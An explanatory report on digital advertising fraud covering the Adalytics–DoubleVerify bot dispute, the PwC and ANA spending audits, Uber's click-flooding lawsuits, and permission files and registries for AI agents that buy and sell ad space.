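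These percentages describe one product on the websites that happened to be in the records, so 77% is not the share of all bots that IAS misses. URLScan visits the pages its users submit, and Adalytics describes the HTTP Archive sample only as "many distinct websites". Neither set of records is a random sample of web pages or of the bots that fraudsters use. The Council had never audited this tool, and IAS's products for advertisers may use other information.

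The data also contained no human visitors, so a tool that labelled every visitor a bot would have had a perfect score, even though publishers could not have used it. To judge a filter, a researcher would also need to know how many real readers it turns away.

An older experiment did use traffic sold for fraud. In 2016 Shailin Dhar, a measurement executive, bought a website, filled it with stolen content and paid a supplier to send it bots. IAS's filter classified 83% of the bots as human, according to Dhar, whose account Adalytics cites. The experiment covered only one site and one supplier, nine years before the dispute, but it makes the 77% less surprising.

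Adalytics has a commercial interest in the dispute. It analyses advertising data for large brands, and the Media Rating Council describes it as positioning itself as a competitor to many of the companies it writes about. Anyone can repeat its search for ads in HTTP Archive's data, which are public, but outsiders can't do the same with the third crawler, whose owner Adalytics agreed not to name.

### Which publishers turned bots away

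The study seems to contradict itself about *The Wall Street Journal* and Reuters. Its summary names both among the sites that showed ads to bots for years, but a later section praises them for blocking bots.

These passages concern different bots. For the later section, Adalytics set an ordinary Chrome browser to send HTTP Archive's user agent and visited various sites. The *Journal*, Reuters and several sites run by the Arena Group, a media company, blocked the browser. *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and *USA Today* let it in and showed it ads. URLScan's bot, however, normally looks like a person using Chrome, so a site that relies on user agents has no basis for blocking it. On 2 January 2024, a muted video ad played to that bot on the *Journal*'s site. DoubleVerify found the same pattern at one of the publishers Adalytics had praised, but DoubleVerify did not name the publisher.

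The *Journal* and Reuters therefore turned away bots that identified themselves as bots. This is worth doing because it costs little and protects advertisers from some waste, but it has no effect on bots disguised as human visitors. The Arena Group told Adalytics that bots made up 25% to 30% of its visits, and sometimes more than 40%. The company argued that publishers lose nothing in the long run by refusing to show ads to bots, because the extra income comes with worse data and less trust from advertisers.

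### DoubleVerify's answer

DoubleVerify reviewed all 115 examples in the study of ads shown to bots and announced that it had correctly identified every "eligible" impression. The eligible impressions came from 43 of the examples. Another 62 contained no sign of DoubleVerify's measurement, and ten were too old for its records. DoubleVerify said it marked the impressions in the 43 examples as invalid after the ads had loaded. The Council did not test the individual examples.

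In its reply, DoubleVerify does not dispute that bots received the ads. It attributed 20 examples to test campaigns in which the pre-bid filter was off. In nine more, the buying platform either could not check user agents against its lists or had not activated the check.

DoubleVerify was right to object to how Adalytics used the word "declared". More than 90% of the published examples involve URLScan, whose chief executive told a DoubleVerify representative that announcing itself as a bot "would defeat the purpose of the tool". Adalytics explains in its methods that URLScan doesn't declare itself, but it also introduces a series of URLScan examples by saying that many of the bots were declared. A reader could easily conclude that in all those cases the companies had failed the very simple test of recognizing a declared bot. The objection doesn't affect the HTTP Archive results, because HTTP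 Archive's bot does declare itself.

DoubleVerify then argued that URLScan is hard to catch because it is closer to sophisticated traffic than to general traffic. But the company had classified nearly 80% of the URLScan-type visits in the 43 examples as general.

Many of the ads contained the phrase "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", and Adalytics suggested that some of these advertisers might be paying for a bot filter. DoubleVerify said that the buying platform had written the phrase, and that at least one of the advertisers had neither switched the filter on nor paid for it. The phrase alone therefore doesn't show that a filter was on and failed.

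*The Wall Street Journal* reported a separate test that is more awkward for DoubleVerify. One publisher compared DoubleVerify's labels with a record of URLScan-type visits to its own pages and found that DoubleVerify missed 21% of those visits. In some other cases the software identified the bot but a brand bought the ad anyway. DoubleVerify (2025) replied that it had not seen the study and that the bots had concealed what they were. It quoted Antoine Vastel, a specialist in bot detection, who considered catching about 80% of evasive bots a very good result, because a stricter filter would reject more real people. That is a fair defence, but an advertiser who hears that a company filters bots may not expect one in five to get through.

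### Nobody had to filter before the bid

In its statement of 11 April 2025, the Media Rating Council said it requires companies to remove general invalid traffic after an ad has loaded. It does not require them to filter this traffic before the bid, and in several situations it discourages doing so. If a platform refuses a bot immediately, the bot's operator learns which disguise failed and can try another. The operator learns less if the platform deducts the bot's traffic afterwards. Deducting it later also keeps the traffic in the advertiser's reports, so the advertiser can see which websites attract bots.

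This reasoning applies to an opponent like Zhukov, who studied the security companies' filters, but hardly to HTTP Archive, which makes no attempt to hide. The Council accepts that the risk is smaller for known bots, and says that platforms and publishers could apply the public lists themselves with "minimal risk". The guidance for OpenRTB, the auction message format, goes further and recommends that both exchanges and bidders reject known crawlers.

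An ad shown to a declared bot therefore does not break the Council's rules, but the platforms had an easy way to prevent it, and their own auction standard recommended doing so. Several had also advertised their partnerships with HUMAN as protection against bots. The Trade Desk said in 2017 that it would be the first platform to block non-human impressions "at the front door". But HUMAN only recommends whether to bid, so an advertiser who read that announcement and saw HUMAN's accreditation could still not know what the platform did with the recommendation.

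### Ads served and money charged

Adalytics showed that bots received ads, but its evidence that advertisers paid for them is much weaker. It says that some clients' invoices and log files suggested platforms had billed those clients for ads shown to declared bots. Its published results come from public data, which contain no invoices. According to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Battles Adalytics Over 'Bot' Report*, Adalytics later told a court that it had never said or implied in the study that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for the ads in question.

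DoubleVerify's evidence also has a gap. The company counts billable impressions, but the buying platform bills the advertiser. DoubleVerify told the *Journal* that the advertiser has to reconcile the count with the platform. The newspaper reported that ad buyers rarely ask for refunds, since verification companies report so few bots.

Suppose the shoe company buys 100 million impressions at $5 per thousand, for $500,000. Its verification company marks 0.3% of them as invalid, so the shoe company could claim $1,500, which its staff may decide isn't worth the trouble. If 5% were actually invalid, the shoe company lost $25,000, but it has no report to support a claim for the other $23,500.

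Some platforms give refunds without waiting for a claim. In September 2024 Per Bjorke, the Google manager who had worked on the 3ve takedown, testified that Google refunds advertisers for invalid traffic and takes the money back from publishers. This protects the shoe company from the bots that Google recognises. Outsiders cannot tell whether the refunds covered the ads in the study, because they cannot compare the impressions, invoices and credits.

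### Why published fraud rates range from 0.03% to 21%

The companies' own rates look impossible to reconcile. DoubleVerify reports the lowest. Spider Labs, another detection vendor, gives an ad fraud rate of 5.58% in its press release *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026). *Jeder fünfte Websitebesuch ungültig*, from the German trade outlet iBusiness, reports a figure of about 21% from the vendor Fraud0.

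| Company | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleVerify, 2025 | Known bots among programmatic impressions, with its pre-bid filter on | Below 0.03% |
| DoubleVerify, 2025 | The same, without the filter | Below 1% |
| Spider Labs, first half of 2026 | Ad fraud | 5.58% |
| Fraud0, 2026 | Invalid visits to websites | About 21% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each company counted. Fraud0 measured visits to websites, many of which involve no advertisement. DoubleVerify's figures count only bots on a list of known ones, so they leave out most of the bots that fraudsters would use.

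The companies also see different parts of the market. For example, a market might offer a million impressions, of which 100,000 (10%) come from bots. A verification company recognises 90,000 of these, and its clients buy the other 910,000 impressions, of which 10,000 (1.1%) come from bots. After the ads load, the company recognises 2,000 of those 10,000 and reports a bot rate of 0.2%. All three percentages are correct, but the company can report only the last one. The 90,000 rejected impressions are still for sale to advertisers who don't use a filter.

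A low rate among protected clients could therefore mean either that the filter removed nearly all the bots or that the company cannot detect the ones that remain. Sending known bots through the system can distinguish between these possibilities. The Adalytics study, despite its faults, did this for one IAS tool.

Estimates for the whole market can be wrong in the other direction. Spider Labs' estimate of $25.3 billion in losses is 5.58% of about $453 billion, so it probably applied its 5.58% rate to digital advertising worldwide. This method would be sound only if the traffic it measured resembled traffic in the rest of the market. Adalytics also quoted very large estimates, including one from Juniper Research. DoubleVerify complained that Juniper was estimating deliberate fraud, which has little to do with a crawler that archives web pages.

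### Senators' letters and a lawsuit

Complaints that the industry tolerates bots long predate the study. In 2016 the US senators Mark Warner and Chuck Schumer wrote to the Federal Trade Commission about the cost of advertising fraud to consumers, and questioned whether voluntary oversight was enough. Warner wrote again in 2018, complaining that major companies had done little. In a passage Adalytics quotes, he asked the agency to investigate possible "willful blindness" to fraud.

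DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising. Adalytics called the suit an attempt by a large corporation to suppress criticism protected by the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*. DoubleVerify argued that it filters bots after ads load and that Adalytics had left out this central fact.

In April 2026, federal Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland let most of the case go ahead. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules* reports that he dismissed only the claim that Adalytics interfered with DoubleVerify's business relationships, and that DoubleVerify may revise and refile it. At this stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the filters worked or who paid for the bots. To win its false advertising claim,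 DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own products.

Even by DoubleVerify's own account, most of the statements it challenged were not literally false, and its case depends mainly on what they implied. According to the legal blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), Maryland law sets an especially demanding standard for such claims. According to the post, DoubleVerify also acknowledged that its pre-bid service removes 99% of unwanted general invalid traffic, not all of it. A year earlier, DoubleVerify had put the reduction in known bots at 75% to 98%, depending on the client's settings. The two figures may measure different things, but an advertiser would want to know which one applies to its own campaign.

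### What changed by late 2026

The Media Rating Council criticised Adalytics for misunderstanding its rules but planned to add some of the study's observations to its audits. It also said that IAS would submit its pre-bid detection for an audit during 2025.

Some platforms have since given their customers more information. In September 2026 BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, began offering its suppliers free audits by Adalytics in addition to its existing filters, according to *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026). The audits are optional, so the sellers with the most to hide can decline them. They also give Adalytics a new conflict of interest, because it now supplies the industry it investigates.

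*Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google Ads added a display showing advertisers how much money its fraud detection and automatic credits have saved them. This addresses the question that the 2025 argument left open, because a credit records money returned. But the display covers only the invalid traffic that Google detects, and Google is reporting on its own performance.

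Advertisers kept using DoubleVerify. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $205.6 million, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). More than half came from services that assess impressions before purchase, which include the disputed bot filter and many other products. Most advertisers pay it a fixed fee per thousand impressions, so its income grows with the number of ads it measures. In October its shareholders approved a sale to the parent company of Nielsen, the audience measurement firm. DoubleVerify expects the sale to close by early 2027 and will stop publishing its accounts once it does.

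## Spending audits and Uber's lawsuits over fake clicks

Advertisers can check for themselves what their money buys by tracing payments through the intermediaries to see who kept what, or by stopping payment for some ads to see whether sales fall. Advertisers' associations in Britain and the United States have sponsored large tracing studies. Uber tried the second method in 2017, when it cut most of its advertising budget and saw almost no change in how many people installed its app. It then sued several of its suppliers.

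### PwC could trace one impression in eight

In 2018 ISBA, the association of British advertisers, set out to measure how much of its members' programmatic spending reached publishers. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the study. ISBA (2020) reports the results for 15 advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, and 12 publishers, including *The Guardian*.

PwC collected records from both ends of the chain. A buying platform records the winning bid for an impression, and an exchange records what it received for the same impression. If PwC could find the impression in both sets of records, it could work out how much each company kept.

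The study ran nine months late because the records were hard to get. The advertisers and publishers wanted to share their data, but the companies between them were unsure whose permission they needed. Up to four companies had to approve the release of a single data set about one part of a chain. The records also came in incompatible formats. One system wrote a date as 11.01.20 and another as 1581900137000, and some listed prices in pounds and others in dollars. Of the 267 million impressions that these advertisers bought from these publishers, PwC could match only 31 million, or 12%. Sam Tomlinson, PwC's lead partner on the study, later argued in *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that these problems were the study's most important finding.

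For the impressions that PwC did match, £100 of spending divided up like this:

| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Publisher | £51 |
| Unexplained | £15 |
| Ad serving, verification and data for the advertiser | £10 |
| Buying platform | £8 |
| Exchange | £8 |
| Agency | £7 |
| Technology for the publisher | £1 |

The unexplained £15, which attracted most of the attention, is the gap between the winning bid in the buying platform's records and the income in the exchange's records. In individual chains, it ranged from nothing to 86% of spending. PwC listed hidden fees, currency conversion, resale between technology companies and its own estimates among the possible causes but could not say how much each contributed, so the gap doesn't show that anyone stole the money.

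The £51 is less certain than it looks, because PwC gave each of about 290 supply chains equal weight, however little money passed through it. Individual publishers received between 49% and 67%, and a simple average across the 12 publishers is 58%. The sample was also narrow, since only 19% of the advertisers' impressions went to these publishers, and the matched impressions were roughly 2% of what the advertisers bought. The average advertiser's ads appeared on more than 40,000 websites, and PwC did not examine the obscure ones, which it expected to look worse.

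PwC repeated the audit, and in January 2023 ISBA announced that publishers' share had risen to 65% and the unexplained share had fallen to 3%. The two changes were about the same size, so some of the money that PwC could not trace in 2020 may have been reaching publishers all along.

Neither result provides much information about fraud. If a bot opens the Leeds newspaper's page, the audit still counts the newspaper's share as money that reached a publisher. ISBA acknowledged that the 2020 study did not cover spending lost to fraud.

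### American advertisers also counted wasted impressions

In 2023 ISBA's American counterpart, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), published a study of 21 companies that spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions. It found that only 36 cents of each dollar entering a buying platform "effectively reaches the consumer". Fees took 29 cents. The other 35 cents went on impressions that were not visible, could not be measured, came from known invalid traffic, or ran on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads.

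American publishers did not necessarily do worse than British ones. By the ANA's figures, about 71 cents of each dollar reached publishers, and the ANA then subtracted the impressions it considered worthless. It also started counting after the agency had taken its fee.

The ANA now publishes a quarterly benchmark. The ANA put the share of spending on effective impressions at 41% in early 2025, and Fiducia (2026), a company that helps produce the benchmark, put it at 45.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Fiducia called 45.1% a new high, although the ANA (2025) had reported 47.1% for the third quarter of 2025. The 2025 report's index included connected television, so the two figures may cover different kinds of ads.

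There has probably been some improvement since 2023, but it's hard to say how much of it the audits caused. The participants are volunteers, and the ANA reports that their number rose from 54 to 86 in the first quarter of 2026. They also changed what they bought. By mid-2025, private marketplaces (auctions open only to invited buyers) made up nearly 88% of programmatic spending in the benchmark, and connected television made up 44% (ANA, 2025). A company might have made either change without an audit.

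ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, the better half of participants in the same audit spent 54.0% of their money on effective impressions, while the worse half spent 32.1%, which is below the 2023 average. Newcomers may have pulled the lower figure down, but an audit doesn't help an advertiser that keeps buying the same things.

The audits deserve the most credit where they identified a specific kind of waste. For example, made-for-advertising sites had fallen to 0.5% of spending by the third quarter of 2025, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark*. An advertiser that learns it is paying for such sites can block them. The benchmark's 0.1% rate for invalid traffic is less reassuring because it leaves out invalid traffic that nobody detected.

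The ANA could measure its influence by giving half of each year's new participants their results immediately and the other half six months later. If the first group improved faster, the audit would probably be the reason.

### Rules for explaining an auction

Some of PwC's unexplained 15% may have come from price changes during and after an auction, which advertisers usually can't see. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Issues Final Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) announced the first standards on what companies should disclose about the auctions they run. An auctioneer has to explain how it picks the winner, sets the price, and uses minimum prices. It also has to explain whether it uses advance information about bids and budgets to adjust the auction, and how often it changes the rules.

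The standards cover search, social media, shopping sites and streaming television as well as ordinary web pages. The project began at Omnicom Media, part of a large advertising group, whose clients would benefit from knowing the rules. The Council does not tell auctioneers how to design an auction, and auctioneers can choose whether to adopt the standards and be audited.

With these disclosures, the shoe company could check whether the price it paid followed from the published rules. It still couldn't match its payment to the newspaper's income unless the companies in between shared their records in a common format, which was PwC's main recommendation in 2020.

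### How false clicks earn credit for real customers

Uber tried to avoid paying for useless ads by paying for results. Its mobile agency was Fetch, a London company owned by the advertising group Dentsu. According to Marketing-Interactive's *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch over alleged ad fraud*, Uber said Fetch was supposed to earn money only when an ad led someone to install the Uber app. Fetch hired ad networks, which bought ad space from publishers or other networks. Another company, TUNE, recorded clicks on the ads. When someone installed the app, TUNE credited whoever had placed the last ad that person clicked.

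A dishonest network can exploit this rule by reporting clicks that never happened, which is called click flooding. Suppose a network falsely reports that a million phones in Chicago clicked on an Uber ad. That week, 3,000 of the phones' owners install Uber because a friend recommended it or they need a ride from the airport. TUNE finds a recent reported click for each of them and credits the network with 3,000 installs. If Uber pays $5 per install, the network earns $15,000 for installs it did not cause.

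This fraud is hard to detect because the customers are real. They take rides and pay for them, so a bot filter doesn't flag them. Paying for results protects an advertiser from fake readers only if the advertiser can tell what caused the results. A market that paid AI agents for referrals based on the last recorded contact would have the same weakness.

Networks can also use automatic redirects, which send a visitor to the app store without a click. TUNE had to match each click to a phone. The phone's ID number gives an exact match, but some clicks came without one, so TUNE matched them by "fingerprinting", which guesses from other details of the device. Uber had allowed fingerprinting, but argued that it was much easier to abuse than matching by ID number.

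### Uber turned off its ads and installs did not fall

In early 2017 Uber's ads kept appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site, although Uber had told its suppliers not to place them there. Kevin Frisch, who ran Uber's performance marketing, took angry calls about this from the chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Frisch began turning off the networks responsible, which accounted for about 10% of the $150 million that Uber spent each year on ads for riders. The number of new riders did not change, according to the Daily Maverick (2021).

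Frisch said in a podcast, quoted in indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, that Uber then cut about two-thirds of that budget, or $100 million a year, with almost no effect on how many people installed the rider app. Installs that Uber had credited to ads now showed up as "organic", meaning not credited to any ad.

Uber's lawyers made a similar claim in court about the suspension of its campaign in March 2017. They said that total installs did not fall substantially and that organic installs rose by almost exactly as much as paid installs fell. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* called this a "telltale sign" of stolen credit. But the rise in organic installs is not additional evidence, because every install is either paid or organic. If paid installs fall and the total stays the same, organic installs must rise by the same amount.

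Ad spending can be wasted without fraud, so the $100 million is not the size of the fraud, though people often describe it that way. For example, a person who was about to install Uber anyway might see a real ad and click on it, which wastes Uber's money without anyone lying. Court documents cited in Parker's *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'* put Uber's payments to Fetch at $82.5 million from 2015 to March 2017, so at least some of the $100 million a year was probably going to suppliers that Uber never accused.

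### Why a coin toss would have been better evidence

Uber made the first cut during the #DeleteUber protest, when many riders were leaving the service, as Frisch recalled in WYTLabs' *How Uber's advertising team combated ad fraud amid period of protest*. The protest probably reduced installs, which would make it more striking that installs held steady. But other events could have raised installs and hidden the effect of losing the ads. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the ads from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

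Pausing ads in randomly chosen places can separate their effect from other changes in demand. Suppose a taxi app gets 1,000 installs a week in each of 40 cities, and it turns off its ads for a month in 20 cities chosen at random. During that month, a rail strike makes taxis more popular everywhere. At the end, the paused cities still get 1,000 installs a week each, while the other cities get 1,150. Comparing the paused cities before and after would suggest that the ads did nothing, but comparing the two groups shows that the ads brought in about 150 installs per city each week.

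Random choice matters because a manager might otherwise pause ads in cities where business was already slow. If a coin toss decides, the two groups should differ only by chance, and the company can calculate how large a difference to expect from chance. The results can still mislead, because a month may be too short to see a slow effect and people who live in one city may see ads in another.

Uber's evidence is still fairly good for a before-and-after comparison, since the second cut was enormous and gave the same result as the first. If the ads had caused a large share of installs, something else would have had to replace nearly all of those installs just as the ads were cut. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

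An advertiser could also pause one network at a time in randomly chosen cities. If a network claimed 500 installs a week in a city and total installs there didn't fall during the pause, the advertiser would have a good reason to drop it. To prove fraud, though, the advertiser would need evidence that the network had lied.

### What Uber alleged and what the courts decided

Uber sued Fetch in September 2017 for at least $40 million and later brought claims against several networks Fetch had hired. No court held a trial on whether any of the companies below had committed fraud.

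| Company | Uber's main allegations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Billed for fake clicks and kept rebates | Court-approved settlement |
| Phunware | Click flooding and false reports of where ads ran | Court penalised it over destroyed evidence; $6 million settlement |
| Taptica | Bought fake or unseen ads | $1.7 million settlement |
| YouAppi | The same, with implausible numbers of clicks | Judge found the first complaint inadequate; Uber amended it |

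Fetch denied the claims. Its chief executive said that Uber had alleged fraud only after months of not paying its bills, according to MediaPost's *Uber Files Lawsuit Against Fetch Media For Ad Fraud*. Uber dropped the federal case in December 2017 and pursued Fetch in a California state court instead. AdExchanger reported that Uber later withdrew its complaint, but a court filing by YouAppi (2020) describes a court-approved settlement.

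The most detailed allegations concern Phunware, a mobile advertising company in Texas. Phunware sued first, seeking about $3 million in unpaid bills from Uber, and Uber responded by claiming that Phunware had fraudulently obtained $17 million. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber alleged that two Phunware employees had investigated and found that most of the installs credited to Phunware came from click flooding. Uber also alleged that Phunware wrote software to replace the names of forbidden sites with those of ordinary apps. In one case, Phunware reported that clicks came from the game *Temple Run 2* when the ad had run on a pornographic search engine. In an October 2016 email, one employee told another that it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber".

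In August 2020 the judge struck out Phunware's complaint and its defence. Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says the judge did so because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and logs of where Uber's ads ran. The firm adds that the court entered a default judgment, so Phunware lost without a trial. The ruling punished Phunware's conduct in the lawsuit and did not establish that the allegations against Phunware were true. It does make them more believable, since the logs could have helped to settle them.

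Two months later the two sides settled for $6 million, of which insurers paid $1.5 million. In Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020), both sides deny any wrongdoing. Tremor International, Taptica's owner, also admitted nothing in its *Uber lawsuit settlement* (2020) and pointed out that no court had ruled on the merits.

### Each supplier could blame another

Some of the evidence in Uber's 2019 suit against five ad networks would be hard to explain innocently. One network claimed to have bought most of its ad space through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it knew of no such purchases. YouAppi's ads in one flashlight app supposedly received 55,430 clicks a day, but the app had only 54,735 daily users. Users would have had to click on an Uber ad more than once a day on average, which is very unlikely.

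YouAppi replied that TUNE, not YouAppi, counted the clicks and decided who got credit. Fetch wrote the reports that Uber read, and YouAppi said it never saw them. It also said that Uber's list of forbidden sites did not arrive until August 2016, more than a year and a half into the two-year campaign. Uber answered that YouAppi had received other reports that showed where the ads really ran.

The judge had already found fault with Uber's first complaint. In passages quoted in YouAppi's brief, she wrote that Uber had not explained how YouAppi would know the click counts were false, and she found the harm unclear because nobody got paid for a click unless an install followed. This overlooks click flooding, in which false clicks take credit for installs that would have happened anyway, but it was Uber's job to explain that. As Uber's opponent, YouAppi probably left out any passages that helped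 Uber.

Uber knew who all these companies were and had approved their role in the campaign, but it didn't have one reliable record of each click that no seller could change. Three companies handled different parts of the record, so Uber had to show which of them knew it was false.

### Whether intermediaries gain from fraud

An intermediary paid by volume earns as much from a fake sale as from a real one, but a cheated client may demand a refund, leave and warn others. Whether the intermediary profits from fake sales overall depends mainly on how often clients find out.

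Suppose a network sells $100 of fake ads, passes $80 to its supplier and keeps $20. The network gains $20 if the client never notices, but loses $80 if the client gets a full refund and the supplier has disappeared. If the client discovers the fraud with probability *p*, the network's expected profit is 20(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, or 20 − 100*p* dollars, so fraud is profitable when *p* is below 20%. If the network would also lose a client worth $300 in future profits, *p* must be below 5%. Refunds and reputation can therefore strongly deter fraud, but they have little effect if the client almost never discovers it.

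Uber had a team that monitored its suppliers but still paid them for about two years before stopping the campaign. Eric Seufert, editor of the trade publication Mobile Dev Memo, told AdExchanger that networks improve their traffic very quickly once a client complains. If he is right, the fear of losing a client motivates networks to improve, but only after the client notices a problem. A network that loses one client can also find another that checks its traffic less.

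Some companies act against fraud on their own. Diego Meller, co-founder of the advertising company Jampp, said the company changed its business model because it kept finding fraud, according to AList. This is one company's account of itself, but it shows that earning money from ads doesn't force a company to accept fraud.

The fear of losing clients can also encourage fraud. If a client judges its suppliers by the number of cheap installs, an honest network will look worse than one that claims credit for installs it didn't cause. Seufert said agencies come to depend on cheap volume to keep their clients. The fraud researcher Augustine Fou also blamed advertisers for demanding more installs than real audiences can supply. If an advertiser used a randomised pause in its ads to measure how many extra customers they brought in, it would at least stop rewarding the wrong supplier.

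Refunds were a weak remedy for Uber. The payments from Phunware and Taptica totaled $7.7 million, about 9% of what Uber paid Fetch, although the Fetch settlement may have added to that. Uber had more leverage over money it had not yet paid. Fetch sued for more than $19 million in unpaid invoices, according to Legal Newsline's *Fetch Media LTD alleges Uber has failed to pay*.

Holding back payment can hurt honest suppliers too. Fetch said its unpaid bills covered the work of more than fifty small businesses, and Uber accused only some of them. The companies that supplied the worst traffic may have lost nothing. Uber's 2019 suit also named 100 unknown defendants, presumably the publishers the networks bought from. Fou doubted Uber would ever get money back from them, because it did not know who they were.

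## Registries and permission files for AI agents that trade advertising

Two public records help advertisers check the AI agents that sell them ad space. A publisher can post a file called adagents.json, which lists the agents that may sell its space and limits what each may sell. IAB Tech Lab's Agent Registry links an agent to the company that runs it. Both follow the approach of ads.txt, the public list of a publisher's authorised seller accounts. Neither record covers how an agent behaves. So far, very little money has passed through the systems these records were built for.

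### How agents book a campaign

A buying agent works for an advertiser or its agency. A selling agent works for a publisher, or for a company that sells the publisher's space. AdCP, the protocol that Scope3 and five other companies launched in October 2025, gives the two agents a common set of commands. The hotel chain that wants to reach people planning a trip to Portugal might use them like this:

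1. The buying agent sends `get_products` and a short brief to a travel magazine's selling agent, which replies with packages of ad space and their prices.
2. The buying agent orders one of them with `create_media_buy`. Prebid's open-source selling agent can ask a person at the magazine to approve the order, or approve it automatically below a threshold that the magazine sets.
3. The selling agent sets up the campaign in the magazine's ad server, much as a member of staff would. The advertising company Swivel does this through its existing connection to an ad server called SpringServe, according to AdTech Explained's *Making the Case for Agentic AI Media Buying* (2025).
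4. The buying agent sends `get_media_buy_delivery` and learns how many impressions ran and how much of the budget they used.

In Prebid's software, the figures in the last step come from the publisher's ad server. Unless the hotel chain also measures the ads itself, it depends on the seller's account of what was delivered. Prebid's agent logs every command, who sent it and what happened. That log would help settle a dispute over an order, but it can't show whether a person saw the ad.

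### Two standards for the same job

AdCP began with buying and audience data, according to VideoWeek (2025), and has since added commands for making ads, managing accounts and setting content rules. A new trade association runs it and gives brands, agencies, publishers and technology companies equal votes.

IAB Tech Lab's rival effort, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), has three parts: a framework for running other companies' code inside an auction, a set of standards and software kits for agents that buy and sell advertising, and the Agent Registry. Digiday's *AdCP vs. IAB Tech Lab* describes the difference as philosophical, since AdCP's founders wanted new standards designed for agents and IAB Tech Lab wanted to adapt its existing ones.

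People in the trade often describe the two as complementary, with AdCP for planning a campaign and AAMP for the auction. Shailley Singh of IAB Tech Lab rejected this description in August 2026 and listed 13 functions that both cover (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). Singh has an interest in defending IAB Tech Lab's standard, but Jochen Schlosser, the technology chief of the advertising software company Adform, also saw little difference between them (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

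Schlosser estimated that building a custom connection to one exchange's deal system takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days using a shared standard. Supporting two standards would use up part of that saving. He expects advertising platforms to translate between AdCP and AAMP so that advertisers don't have to choose. But translation could drop a limit that a publisher has put on a permission if the other format has no field for it.

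### What adagents.json can reject

The publisher posts adagents.json at a fixed address on its website, as it does with ads.txt. Each entry gives an agent's web address and states which of the publisher's sites or apps the agent may sell advertising on. Optional fields narrow the permission.

Suppose the travel magazine lets a reseller sell the banners below its articles to readers in Britain and Ireland from June to September 2026. In October the reseller's agent offers the hotel chain video ads on the magazine's homepage for readers in Germany. The agent says the offer comes straight from the publisher and is available nowhere else.

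| Field | What it sets | The magazine's entry | The reseller's offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delegation_type` | Whether the agent is a direct route to the publisher, sells on its behalf or sells as a network | `delegated` | Direct | Conflict |
| `placement_ids` | Which ad spaces it may sell | Banners below articles | Homepage video | Reject |
| `countries` | Where it may sell them | Britain, Ireland | Germany | Reject |
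| `effective_from`, `effective_until` | When the permission starts and ends | June to September | October | Reject |
| `exclusive` | Whether this is the only route to the space | No | Only route | Conflict |
| `signing_keys` | Keys for checking the agent's signed replies | The reseller's key | Signed with that key | Pass |

This offer would pass the ads.txt check because the magazine's ads.txt file lists the reseller's account, and a line in that file covers every ad space, country and date.

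The signature passes because the offer did come from the reseller. It would fail if a stranger had copied the reseller's name without its private key. But buyers can't yet count on signatures. AdCP's *Release notes* show that version 3.1 requires signed replies when a company confirms a claim about a brand, but the protocol won't require signing for requests in general until version 4.0, which is still planned.

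If the reseller had offered banners to British readers in September, every field would have matched, even if the readers were bots. A dubious travel site could also post its own adagents.json file listing the reseller's agent. A buyer would then see an authorised agent but learn little about the company behind the site, as with shared seller IDs.

AdCP handles false claims of ownership better than ads.txt. A company can post a brand.json file naming its parent company, but under version 3.1 others should trust the claim only if the parent's file also names the company. A fake sports site can name a respectable publisher as its owner in either system, but under AdCP the publisher would also have to name the site in its own file.

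### The buyer's software may ignore the limits

A limit in adagents.json protects only buyers whose software reads it. AdCP publishes Python code for reading the file. A version from around May 2026 checked whether the file listed the agent's address and whether the agent was allowed to sell ads on the site or app. It did not check placements, countries or dates, so it would have accepted the reseller's October offer.

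That version also seems to have misread newer files. It looked for an agent's permitted sites in a field called `properties`, and treated a missing or empty field as permission to sell everything. Newer files listed the sites in `property_ids` instead. By the code's logic, an entry that used `property_ids` to limit the reseller to the magazine's website would also let it sell the magazine's app.

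Sulvo's *adagents.json*, a help page from a company that sells ad space for publishers, warns of the opposite behaviour, that agents ignore an entry that doesn't state what the listed agent may sell. AdCP may have corrected its code since May, and large buyers may write their own. But a publisher can't tell from its own file which rule a given buyer applies.

As written, AdCP is stricter than ads.txt about publishers that have no file. AdCP's Python code leaves them out of its results, whereas buyers kept purchasing from many websites without an ads.txt file. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards* quotes Brian O'Kelley, chief executive of Scope3, as writing that the protocol "requires publishers to register sales agents publicly". Buyers must then check the publisher's domain. Sulvo tells its customers that AdCP buyers will skip any ad space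 a publisher has not declared.

These are rules and predictions from companies that support AdCP. None of the companies names a buyer that has refused an unlisted agent in a live sale, so it is unclear whether any has. Evidence of a refusal would matter because buying platforms could also download ads.txt files without enforcing them.

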